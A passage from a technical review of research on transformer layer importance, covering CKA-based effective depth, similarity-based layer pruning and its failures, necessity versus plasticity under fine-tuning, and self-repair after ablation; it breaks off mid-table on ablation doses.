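where ||·|| is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA compares the relations between passages. For each layer, make a table of the dot products between every pair of passages. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two layers' tables. It is 1 if they match up to a scale factor and 0 if the two layers' vectors are uncorrelated. Rotating the whole stream leaves every dot product unchanged, so CKA can't detect a rotation.

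The next step averages CKA over all pairs of layers that are k layers apart, which gives ρ(k). D_eff combines these averages for a model with L layers:

```
D_eff = L / ( 1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/L) ρ(k) )        k = 1, …, L − 1
```

The weight 1 − k/L is proportional to L − k, the number of layer pairs at distance k. Larger distances therefore count for less, but every pair counts equally. The formula simplifies to one divided by the average CKA over all L² combinations of layers, including each layer with itself. It ranges from 1, if all the streams are alike, to L, if no two are related.

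### Why D_eff stays below 2

A residual stream can't come anywhere near L under normal conditions, because each state contains all the updates before it. Suppose the stream after l layers is the sum of l updates. The updates are uncorrelated with one another across passages, and each has the same covariance matrix C, which records how its entries vary together. For l < m, the two streams have only the first l updates in common, so the covariance between them is lC. Their own covariance matrices are lC and mC. The similarity is then

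```
CKA(H_l, H_m) = ||lC||² / ( ||lC|| · ||mC|| ) = l² / (l·m) = l/m
```

The residual streams after 20 and 40 layers have a CKA of 0.5, even though everything the 20 layers in between added was unrelated to what was already there.

To get D_eff, add up the similarities. Layer m contributes 1 for the comparison with itself and 2(1 + 2 + … + (m − 1))/m = m − 1 for the comparisons with all earlier layers, each counted in both orders. That makes m in total. Summing over all layers gives L(L + 1)/2, and therefore

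```
D_eff = L² / ( L(L + 1)/2 ) = 2L / (L + 1)
```

The value is 1.5 with three layers and 1.97 with 64, and it never reaches 2. Gahtan and colleagues compare measured models with this value, which they describe as an idealisation, not a target or the value expected by chance.

For Qwen3.5-27B, the measured D_eff of 1.34 is 32 per cent below the reference of 1.97. The corresponding average CKA is about 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the reference. Dividing D_eff by the number of layers gives 0.021 for the model and 0.031 for the idealised stream, in which every layer contributes something unrelated to the rest. The model's 0.021 therefore doesn't mean that it uses 2 per cent of its depth.

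### What can lower it further

Even the gap below the reference may not come from redundant layers. The derivation assumes that all updates share one covariance matrix, so they vary in the same directions. If each layer instead writes equally strong, uncorrelated updates into its own separate set of directions, the size of the accumulated covariance matrix grows with the square root of the number of layers, and CKA becomes √(l/m) instead of l/m. D_eff for a 32-layer model then falls to about 1.46, a quarter below the reference, although the layers have less in common.

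Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a measured D_eff of 1.47. The agreement with the prediction is probably a coincidence, since the model's updates differ in size and are correlated. But a gap of this size between layer count and D_eff is compatible with each layer writing something new.

Correlation between updates also lowers D_eff, and composition can cause such correlation. Suppose each layer reads the feature that the previous layer wrote and copies it into an empty slot. Each layer depends on the one before it, and every update is at right angles to the stream, so the residual cosine similarity is 0 throughout. But all the slots are strong for the same passages and weak for the same others. The tables of dot products therefore match at every depth, so CKA is always 1 and D_eff is as low as possible. Layers that repeat one another's work would give the same D_eff.

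To find out what causes the gap in real models, Gahtan and colleagues recalculated the reference using each model's measured update sizes and initial embedding. All sixteen models still had a lower D_eff than the reference. Adding the measured similarity between updates lowered the predicted D_eff below the measured one in every model. This similarity therefore more than accounts for the gap, but D_eff can't show whether it arises because layers build on one another, respond to the same input, or do the same thing.

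### Sixteen models, and the same models untrained

D_eff lies between 1.08 and 2.30 in all sixteen models, which have between 6 and 64 layers. The gaps cluster by family:

| Models | Gap below 2L/(L + 1) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 27B | 32 to 44% |
| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B | 40 to 41% |
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | 23 to 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18% *above* the reference |

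Part of this pattern comes from the very long first-position vectors in some models, which can dominate the average over a passage. To control for this, Gahtan and colleagues repeated the measurement using a single position after the first, scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging, or removing the one or three directions in which the passages varied most.

Gemma 3 12B fell 27 to 42 per cent below the reference under every control. Excluding the first token widened Llama 3.1 8B's gap from 24 to 41 per cent. After scaling the tokens, all sixteen models were 30 to 45 per cent below the reference. Much of the apparent difference between families had therefore come from vector length. Results were less uniform with a single position, which put the six-layer Pythia 70M slightly above the reference and reduced Qwen3.5-9B's gap from 41 to 16 per cent.

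The study also measured nine of the models with random weights to see how much of D_eff comes from training. D_eff/L differed by at most 0.018 between the trained and random versions. Layers with random weights haven't learned to compose anything, so D_eff can't be a count of the layers that do useful work.

Dividing by L makes the two versions look more alike than they are, though. The largest difference is in Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers. Its values of 0.063 with random weights and 0.045 with trained ones correspond to a D_eff of about 1.5 and 1.1, a large difference for a quantity that rarely exceeds 2. In Llama 3.1 8B, training instead raised D_eff from about 1.1 to 1.5. For seven architectures, the study used five sets of random weights each, and the trained value fell outside their range every time. Training therefore changes the similarity between layers, but not in a consistent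 direction.

Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low D_eff is not evidence of unused layers, and they advise against using it to measure ability or choose layers for removal. Pruning studies typically report that 25 to 50 per cent of layers can be removed, whereas treating D_eff/L as the share of layers in use would suggest removing more than 90 per cent of a large model's layers.

A high D_eff/L isn't necessarily desirable either. In a small 12-layer model trained on Shakespeare's text letter by letter, they multiplied the stream by a factor γ before each attention and each MLP update. At γ = 0.75, D_eff/L was almost the same as in the normal model (0.092 against 0.094). At γ = 0.5, where only a quarter of the stream survives each layer, it rose to 0.124, and at γ = 0.25 to 0.268. But at both of these lower settings, the model predicted letters no better than it could have from their overall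 frequencies. Overfitting had also made the normal model this bad by the end of the run, though its loss had been much lower earlier in training.

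## When a small change to the stream matters a great deal

Since 2024, researchers have mostly used input–output similarity to choose layers for removal. Two preprints from March 2024 helped establish the practice. *ShortGPT* (Men et al.) removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence, which is one minus the input–output similarity. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al.) removed runs of consecutive layers that changed the stream little, and used the results to draw conclusions about what deep layers do.

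In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusions Gromov and colleagues drew from removing layers from Llama 2 70B. When Gromov and colleagues began removing layers, the model's accuracy held up on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, but on GSM8K and HellaSwag it fell at once and kept falling. Gromov and colleagues inferred that reasoning tasks need all the layers, because the model has to compute intermediate steps, while recalling facts doesn't need the deep ones.

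This inference assumes that the similarity score finds the least important layers. If it doesn't, the fall on HellaSwag may only show that the wrong layers were removed. For small updates, the score mainly measures the update's length, so the assumption holds only if short updates rarely matter.

### A layer that scores lowest and decides every answer

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that the score can fail completely. For any set of distinct, labelled examples and any small number ε, there is a transformer that labels every example correctly and has a middle layer with a score of exactly ε, lower than any other layer's. Removing this layer makes the model get every example wrong.

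The proof starts with a simple case in which the stream has three entries and the right answer is always "class 0". The model answers "class 0" if the first entry is larger than the second and "class 1" if it isn't, and ignores the third. The stream starts as (0, 1, 0), and three layers write to it. With 10 as the size of the large entries, this gives:

| Layer | Update | Stream afterwards | Score (1 − cosine) |
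|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| 3 | (10, 0, −10) | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

Layer 3 adds ten times the first entry. If we remove layer 2, that entry is zero, so layer 3 adds nothing, the stream ends as (0, 1, 0), and the model outputs "class 1". A pruning method that ranks layers by the score would remove layer 2 first. We can bring layer 2's score as close to zero as we like by replacing 10 with larger numbers.

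Hinostroza and colleagues name two conditions for such a failure. Later layers must amplify the small change (a "snowball effect"), and some dimensions must not affect the answer. Other layers can then get high scores by making large changes in those dimensions, as layer 1 does with the third entry, even though these changes don't affect the output.

The second condition is enough on its own. Suppose layer 2 writes 2 instead of 1, and layer 3 only removes the 10. The stream ends as (2, 1, 0), so layer 2 still determines the answer, yet it still has the lowest score, 0.02 against 0.90 and 0.78 for the other two layers. With amplification, the write can be small even compared with the features that matter. In the original version, layer 2 could write 0.2 and the first entry would still end at 2.2, above the second entry's 1.

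Layer skipping would distinguish these two versions. With amplification, skipping layer 2 changes layer 3's update from (10, 0, −10) to (0, 0, −10), a layer effect of 0.71. Without amplification, skipping layer 2 leaves layer 3's update unchanged, so the effect is 0. The output depends entirely on layer 2 in both versions, but a later layer builds on layer 2 only in the version with amplification.

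To cover any set of labels, the full proof uses a model that memorises the examples. The embedding of each example contains its label, layer 2 copies the label to where the output matrix can read it, and layer 3 amplifies the copy. Layer 3 also writes a weak signal for a wrong label, so accuracy drops to zero rather than to chance. The theorem shows that a low score can't guarantee that a layer is dispensable, but nobody would train a model like this one, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the failure to be common.

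Something similar could arise in trained models through induction heads. The early head may add only a short vector at "Kowalska". The later head exponentiates its attention scores, so a modest difference between them can still send most of its attention to that position. The early layer would get a low score because it added little to the stream, even though the later layer's much larger addition depends on it.

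### Removing layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo

To see how often the score misleads in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three 32-layer models and measured the accuracy that remained. They express the damage as the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears:

```
relevance = 1 − max(accuracy without the layer − chance, 0)
                / (accuracy of the full model − chance)
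```

If a model gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, but only 60 per cent without one of its layers, it loses 20 of its 30 points above chance, so the layer's relevance is 0.67. A negative value means the model does better without the layer. When the full model barely beats chance, the denominator (its margin above chance) is tiny, so a difference of a few questions can produce a very large value.

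They compared the damage with the similarity score on ten datasets, six of them multiple-choice tests. The other four (C4, LIMA, CodeAlpaca and MathInstruct) contain web text, conversations, code and mathematics, and accuracy on these means correctly predicting the last token of each example. They left out the first two and last two layers, outliers that are easy to recognise as important and would probably have made the score look better.

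The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A working score should correlate negatively with the change in accuracy, because a layer that changes the stream more has a higher score and removing it should reduce accuracy more. The sign is therefore as expected in all three models, but a linear fit on the score would explain only about 21, 5 and 2 per cent of the variance in the accuracy change.

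The most striking failure is OLMo's layer 16, which has one of the low scores. Removing it lowers accuracy by 66 per cent on average over the ten datasets, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, falls to chance. Hinostroza and colleagues call this a snowball effect. The result fits that description, but they measured only the low score and the final loss of accuracy, not whether the change grew through the later layers. A long stream with many entries that are irrelevant to these tests could also produce a low score and a large loss of accuracy. Measuring the layer effects of layer 16 would help to decide between these explanations.

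### What a 93.8 per cent error rate is worth

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 remaining layers of each model, once by similarity score and once by actual damage. Across three models and ten datasets, the similarity rank was wrong in 93.8 per cent of cases.

An exact match between two rankings of 28 layers is a very strict test, so this result is less damning than it sounds. A random order would get 96.4 per cent of ranks wrong. Even a nearly perfect ranking would get every rank wrong if it swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, placing the second layer first and the first second, and so on. The similarity score gave the exact rank in about 52 of 840 cases, compared with 30 expected by chance.

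The true ranks aren't very reliable either. Many middle layers cause almost no damage when skipped, so whether one of them ranks tenth or fifteenth can depend on a handful of questions.

Their second figure counts only substantial errors, which make up 53.6 per cent of cases. It also needs a comparison with chance. A random order would put 70 per cent of layers more than four ranks from their true place, and 54 per cent more than seven ranks away. So 53.6 per cent is somewhat better than chance if a substantial error means more than four ranks, but no better if it means more than seven.

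The correlations are more informative than either error rate, but they also mix two kinds of failure. A layer's similarity score hardly changes between datasets, while the damage changes a lot, so even if the score identified the most important layers on average, it couldn't predict on which of the ten datasets each one matters. For the multiple-choice tests, Hinostroza and colleagues also used different prompts for the two measurements, listing all the answer options in the text when they measured similarity but presenting each option separately when they measured accuracy.

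### The case for the cheap score

Similarity is faster to compute than damage, because one run over the sample texts scores every layer, whereas measuring damage takes a separate run for each layer. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. This took under nine minutes on average with the similarity score and 4.6 hours with their own score, about 32 times as long.

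The more expensive measure is also better only if the sample texts resemble the tasks that matter. They removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B in three ways and averaged its accuracy over eight benchmarks, where the full model gets 70.0 per cent:

| Texts used to choose the layers | Similarity | Accuracy-based |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own training questions | 59.5 | 67.5 |
| A mixture from all eight training sets | 60.1 | 65.0 |
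| Generic web text | 59.7 | 50.2 |

With web text, similarity beat the paper's own method and the five others tested. Its result stays near 60 per cent whatever texts it uses. A score that ignores the task can't tailor the choice of layers to a benchmark, which also prevents it from tailoring the choice to the wrong one.

When a quarter of the layers are removed, briefly retraining the smaller model, which pruning researchers call healing, removes most of the difference between choosing layers by accuracy and choosing them by similarity. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the healed models scored 60.5 when the layers were chosen by accuracy and 59.6 when they were chosen by similarity. Both scores are slightly too high because the number of training rounds was picked using the test questions. With half the layers removed, the difference is much larger. Choosing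 by accuracy scores 42.2, choosing by similarity scores 31.2, and choosing at random scores 20.5.

The similarity score is therefore a reasonable tool for someone who wants a smaller general-purpose model and can retrain it. This doesn't help anyone who wants to know what a layer does. Retraining can replace a lost computation with a new one, so good performance after retraining doesn't show that the removed layer did nothing.

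The choice of score does affect Gromov and colleagues' conclusion. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B, removing one layer at a time and remeasuring after each removal. They always chose the layer whose removal did the least damage on the task's training questions. The model kept more than 75 per cent accuracy on HellaSwag with 22 per cent of its layers removed, so HellaSwag doesn't need every layer. Part of this improvement comes from the step-by-step procedure, since applying the similarity score in the same way also reduced the early drop. On GSM8K, removing two layers did little damage, but the model could not lose nearly as many as on HellaSwag. The claim that reasoning needs most of the model's depth therefore holds up better for GSM8K than for HellaSwag.

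### One layer, several amounts of damage

The damage from removing a layer depends on the dataset, so even measuring it directly, rather than estimating it from similarity, doesn't give the layer a single importance score. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowers accuracy by about 41 per cent on MathInstruct and by about 1 per cent on CodeAlpaca. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raises accuracy by about 25 per cent on MathInstruct and lowers it by about 6 per cent on CodeAlpaca. Both datasets test accuracy on only one token per example, so layer 14 may have nothing to do with solving mathematical problems.

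*What Matters in Transformers* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scored layers by similarity. Its heatmaps showed nearly the same pattern on every dataset, and it concluded that some layers are unimportant whatever the task. But Hinostroza and colleagues found far more variation between datasets with the accuracy-based score, and a statistical test confirmed the difference in all three models. Some extra variation is expected from noise alone, because accuracy depends on a limited number of right-or-wrong answers, while the similarity score averages over a great many tokens.

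Their pruning experiments avoid this problem because they choose the layers on one set of questions and test the model on another. With a quarter of Llama 3 8B removed, the model scores 63 per cent on MMLU when the layers were chosen using MMLU's own training questions. It scores between 28 and 50 per cent when they were chosen using another benchmark's questions, where guessing gives 25. The layers that matter for MMLU are therefore different from those that matter for the other tests. The choice of questions matters less for HellaSwag, where the model does slightly better when the layers were chosen using easy science questions (73.6 per cent) than using HellaSwag's own (71.5 per cent).

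The damage also depends on which other layers are present. In Mistral, Hinostroza and colleagues removed the eight layers that had each done the least damage on MathInstruct when removed alone, and accuracy fell to 0.22. When they instead measured the damage again after every removal, they removed a different set of eight, and accuracy was 0.44. Layer 17 was moderately relevant at first but became highly relevant once some later layers were gone. Such shifts happen partly because the remaining layers can compensate for a missing one, up to a point.

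### Choosing an answer and writing one

Even on the same questions, the damage from removing layers depends on how the researcher collects the model's answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* tests this on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Likelihood scoring involves no writing by the model and counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Under generation, the model writes text until it reaches an answer. Only removing the earliest layers does much damage under likelihood scoring, but removing middle and deep layers also causes substantial drops under generation.

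The paper concludes that likelihood scoring underestimates how much models rely on their depth, and that deep layers support multi-step reasoning and coherence over long text. The first conclusion holds if the goal is to generate text. The second is only one possible explanation, because damage to a model can lower generation scores more than likelihood scores even when reasoning isn't involved. Suppose that removing a layer makes the model write a ruinous token 1 per cent of the time. A likelihood test that depends on a single prediction would lose about one percentage point, but a 200-token answer would avoid such an error only 13 per cent of the time. A damaged model can also get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, but it gets none right if it has to write the answers and produces nonsense.

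This also complicates the paper's comparisons between tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing an early layer lowers HellaSwag accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing a later one hardly changes it. In a retrieval task where the model has to find the value that belongs to a key, removing one of the first few layers lowers accuracy by up to 80 points, and removing any other layer has almost no effect. In GSM8K, however, middle and deep layers matter a great deal. The paper used likelihood scoring for the first two tasks and generation for GSM8K, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the task. MathQA is a fairer comparison because it also consists of mathematics problems but uses likelihood scoring. Removing middle layers does lower accuracy on MathQA, but the drop is at most 8 points even for early layers.

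In Qwen3-8B, removing any one of several layers sharply lowers accuracy on GSM8K, in the worst cases by more than 50 points. Layer 35 is one of them, and removing just one of its attention heads can lower accuracy by around 60 points. It is the last of the model's 36 layers, so no later layer can build on its output. It may compose new features, or it may only put the stream into the form that the output matrix requires. Removing it would do a lot of damage either way, so a drop in accuracy can't by itself identify a layer that composes.

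### Layers that a model needs and layers that training changes

Researchers who fine-tune a model for a new task use "important" in yet another sense, for the layers that change most during that training. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a layer's *necessity*, the rise in loss when the model skips it, from its *plasticity*, how much its weights change during fine-tuning. Most of the fine-tuning in the paper uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them.

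Gradients, which some methods use instead, measure something else again. Suppose that each of two layers has a single weight w, and that each contributes ½k(w − w\*)² to the loss on the new task. Here w\* is the best value of the weight, and k determines how steeply the loss rises away from it. The gradient is the slope at the current weight, plasticity is the distance from w to w\*, and necessity is the rise in loss when w becomes zero:

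| | k | w | w\* | Size of gradient | Weight change | Damage if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 10 | 2 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 22 |
| Layer B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Layers A and B have equal gradients, but layer B changes ten times as much in training, while removing layer A does about fifteen times as much damage. Layer A is near its best value and the loss curves steeply around it, so a small step reaches the minimum and a large one greatly increases the loss. Abbes and colleagues describe the gradient as a tangent, the weight change as a chord and ablation as a jump. The three measures would agree if the loss had the same simple curved shape in every layer, or if removing a layer were an infinitesimal change. Neither is true of a deep transformer. Input–output similarity differs from all three because it doesn't involve the loss.

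To compare necessity and plasticity, they ranked each model's layers by each measure and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over ten tasks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Model | Correlation | Layer 0's share of all ablation damage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.74 | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.48 | 49% |
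| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.62 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.01 | 61% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.25 | 89% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.47 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.23 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.06 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.07 | 60% |

In every transformer up to 14B parameters, the two rankings are negatively correlated, with early layers tending to be the necessary ones and late layers changing most. In the two largest transformers, the rankings are unrelated. The negative correlation is clear in the smaller Llama models and fairly weak in Qwen3, where it is already close to zero at 14B. It stayed negative in all eight transformers up to 14B when Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, and for Qwen3-14B it was −0.23. Four Mamba models, which process text through a recurrent state instead of attention, have positive correlations between 0.22 and 0.28.

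The claim that early layers are the most necessary needs some qualification. Most of the damage comes from layer 0, the first layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the other 27 layers account for 6 per cent of the damage between them, so much of that model's ranking depends on very small differences. Excluding layer 0 from the calculation only slightly weakens the average correlation for models up to 14B, from −0.39 to −0.35. But the other necessary layers are quite scattered. In Llama 3.1 8B, the necessary layers are typically 0, 1, 2, 7, 14 and 31, the last layer. And when Abbes and colleagues compared only the MLPs of Qwen3-8B with one another, the correlation became slightly positive, at 0.15.

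They attribute the near-zero values to a change in plasticity. In Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning changes a group of early layers (4 to 6) as well as the last few, so the plastic layers overlap more with the necessary ones. Qwen3-14B has the same two groups, which fits its weak correlation. The explanation fits Llama 3.1 70B less well, because the layers that change most still cluster near the end for most tasks.

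Abbes and colleagues also offer a theorem on why transformers should show the opposition, but it guarantees very little. It assumes that fine-tuning mainly changes late layers, and proves only that the first half of the network accounts for some minimum share of the ablation damage:

```
share of damage in the first half  ≥  κ / (κ + L(1 + β)^L)
```

L is the number of layers, κ is roughly how many times larger the first layer's update is than any other layer's, and β limits how strongly a layer's update responds to changes in its input. With 32 layers, κ = 10 and β = 0.1, the guaranteed share is 1.5 per cent. The paper's estimates of curvature, the k of the example above, are more helpful. In the transformers where curvature was estimated, layers with higher curvature did more damage when removed and changed less in training.

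The distinction matters in practice when a model is trained on one task and then another. Abbes and colleagues did this with five transformers, adapting either the layers that change most on the first task or those that change least. Perplexity on the first task then rose 3.2-fold on average when they adapted the layers that change most, and 2.3-fold when they adapted those that change least. Much of this gap comes from Qwen3-0.6B, where the increases were 6.8-fold and 2.7-fold, but the difference is in the same direction for the other four models. This is probably because both tasks change the same few late layers most, so training on the second partly overwrites what the model learned from the first.

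## Why models tolerate missing layers, and what that does to ablation

Researchers use ablation, removing or replacing part of a model, to learn what that part does in the intact model, but they observe the behavior of the damaged one. Ablation understates the part's role if the rest of the network can compensate for the change, and overstates it if the change also disrupts layers that never used the part's output.

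### Paths around a missing layer

Some of the tolerance comes from the residual stream itself. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, worked this out for image classifiers with the same additive structure. With two layers, the output is

```
h + g_1(h) + g_2(h + g_1(h))
```

If g_2 were linear, the last term would split into g_2(h) + g_2(g_1(h)). The output would then be a sum over four paths: one through neither layer, one through each layer alone and one through both. Each extra layer doubles the number of paths, so n layers give 2^n. Deleting a layer removes only the half that go through it. A network without a residual stream has a single path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

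Veit and colleagues tested this on small images in ten categories. Deleting any one layer of VGG, a 15-layer network without a residual stream, reduced it to guessing. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 removable blocks, hardly any deletion made a noticeable difference, apart from blocks that lower the image's resolution. Deleting more blocks raised the error gradually. With ten gone the error was still only about 0.2, although just one path in 1,024 remained. (The paper puts the remaining share at about a millionth, which seems to be a slip.)

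Counting paths overstates how much a deletion removes. Suppose each of 80 linear layers adds a tenth of its input to the residual stream. Deleting one layer cuts half the paths but lowers the output by only 9 per cent, because long paths contribute very little. The average path goes through about 7 layers when paths are weighted by contribution, compared with 40 when they count equally. Veit and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the gradient during training. Most paths in their network go through 19 to 35 blocks, but those longer than about 20 carried almost none of the gradient.

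Real layers are nonlinear, so the output isn't exactly a sum over paths. Counting paths also doesn't show which ones the output depends on. For example, only a quarter of all paths go through both of the layers that form an induction head, but the head's copying depends on them. Paths that bypass a deleted layer can explain why the model still works on most text, but that layer may have composed something that a few tokens needed.

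### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran a larger test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original models' prediction accuracy.

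That range can't include the first layer, where either intervention was catastrophic. The model spread its probability over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2, which largely kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is sturdier because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

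In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some operations can run in either order. Results from running layers in parallel also suggest that neighbouring layers depend weakly on each other. But a swap still adds both layers' updates to the residual stream, so it should usually do less harm than a deletion even when the order matters somewhat.

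They propose that every model goes through four stages:

| Stage | Where | What it does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joins fragments into words and names | Attention concentrates on the previous five tokens; deletion is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Builds features from context | Probes improve, but the logit lens hardly approaches the final prediction |
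| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turns features into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, peaking at about 85 per cent of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The first layer may be fragile because it acts as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP's input depends only on the current token. All later layers learned to work with its output, and without it they receive vectors unlike any from training.

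The middle two stages matter most for composition, but deleting layers doesn't distinguish them. Lad and colleagues infer "ensembling", in which the outputs of many components combine to predict the next token, partly from the model's tolerance of missing layers. But the model also tolerates the loss of layers in the feature-engineering stage, where it supposedly builds its features. Another piece of evidence is that a probe reading several neurons predicts the ending "-ing" better than a probe reading one. But more inputs would usually help a probe, whether or not the model combines those neurons in the same way. Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy.

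### When later layers make up the difference

Paths that bypass a missing layer carry the same information as before, but later layers can also change what they write. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. It used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer in two ways.

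The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. They compute it by applying the output matrix to the layer's output, with the final normalisation held at its usual scale. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let everything after it run. They ablate by resampling, which means replacing the attention or MLP output with the output from another prompt, and they use 15 such replacements.

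For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also break later layers. In two worked cases, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

Late MLPs also compensate for a missing layer. In the intact model they often lower the leading token's logit, and they lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is missing. At middle layers, where the effects are strongest, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response grows with the depth of the ablated layer, and they made almost all of the response after an ablation at layer 23.

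A small example shows how a direct effect of 2 logits can appear as a total effect of 0.8:

| Contribution to the logit of "Kowalska" | Normal run | Layer ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The ablated layer | 2.0 | 0 |
| A later attention layer | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A late MLP | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 6.3 | 5.5 |

The two later components recover 0.6 logits each, so they restore 1.2 of the 2 logits the ablation removed. Ranking layers by total effect would place this layer below one with a direct effect of 1 and no compensation.

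Wang and colleagues had already found "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022, and suggested that dropout might have produced them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and shows the same behaviour, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues also report that other downstream attention layers hardly changed their contribution to the logit. They add that those layers may still have used the missing layer's features, because the backup layer might have replaced those features too. That possibility matters more for composition than the change in the logit does, but they didn't test it.

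### Repair that comes from rescaling

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. In the example above, self-repair is −0.8 − (−2) = 1.2.

They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the repair also came from a component that computes nothing about the text, the final normalisation. If S is the scale it divides by in the normal run and S' the scale after the ablation, and no other component changes, then

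```
change in logit = (S/S' − 1) · logit + (S/S') · change in direct effect
```

Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S' is smaller than S and normalisation amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S' is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by (15 × 0.02) − (0.5 × 1.02) = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, without any response from later layers.

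How often the scale shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the scale shrank in 91 per cent of cases when the replacement came from another text, in 99 per cent when it was the head's average output, and in every case when it was zero. For a different head, in the last layer, replacing the output with zero could raise the correct logit even when the head's direct effect had been positive. No attention or MLP follows that head, so only normalisation could be responsible.

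Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30 per cent, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. The difference is large. If a model restores 60 per cent of a direct effect, for example, 30 per cent of the direct effect is half of the repair. Their calculation uses the direct effect and limits each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

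Much of the rest comes from later components, including a few MLP neurons that normally write against the head's output and do so less when the head is missing. In Llama 7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the single most active neuron restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The neurons involved change with the prompt. This resembles the opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured, but the evidence here concerns one token's logit.

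Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it writes a signal that stops the others. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. However, they note that induction heads, which rely on composition, and the earlier heads that supply their "previous token" feature don't seem to have backups. The observation is anecdotal, but if it holds, ablation may be more reliable for this kind of circuit than for heads that promote an answer directly.

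### Ablation as a dose

These accounts describe components that respond to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that the components were already opposing the ablated part in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition. On this view, the amount of compensation depends on where the replacement puts the activation.

They tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, the "core", that carry a little over half of the model's true-or-false verdict. If a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a' on its partner, the dose of a replacement value v is

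```
λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ      with m = (a + a')/2 and Δ = a' − a
```

The dose measures position between the two statements, in units of their own difference, so it isn't simply a distance from the normal activation. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, and averages 2.3 over the dataset:

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
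|---|---|---|
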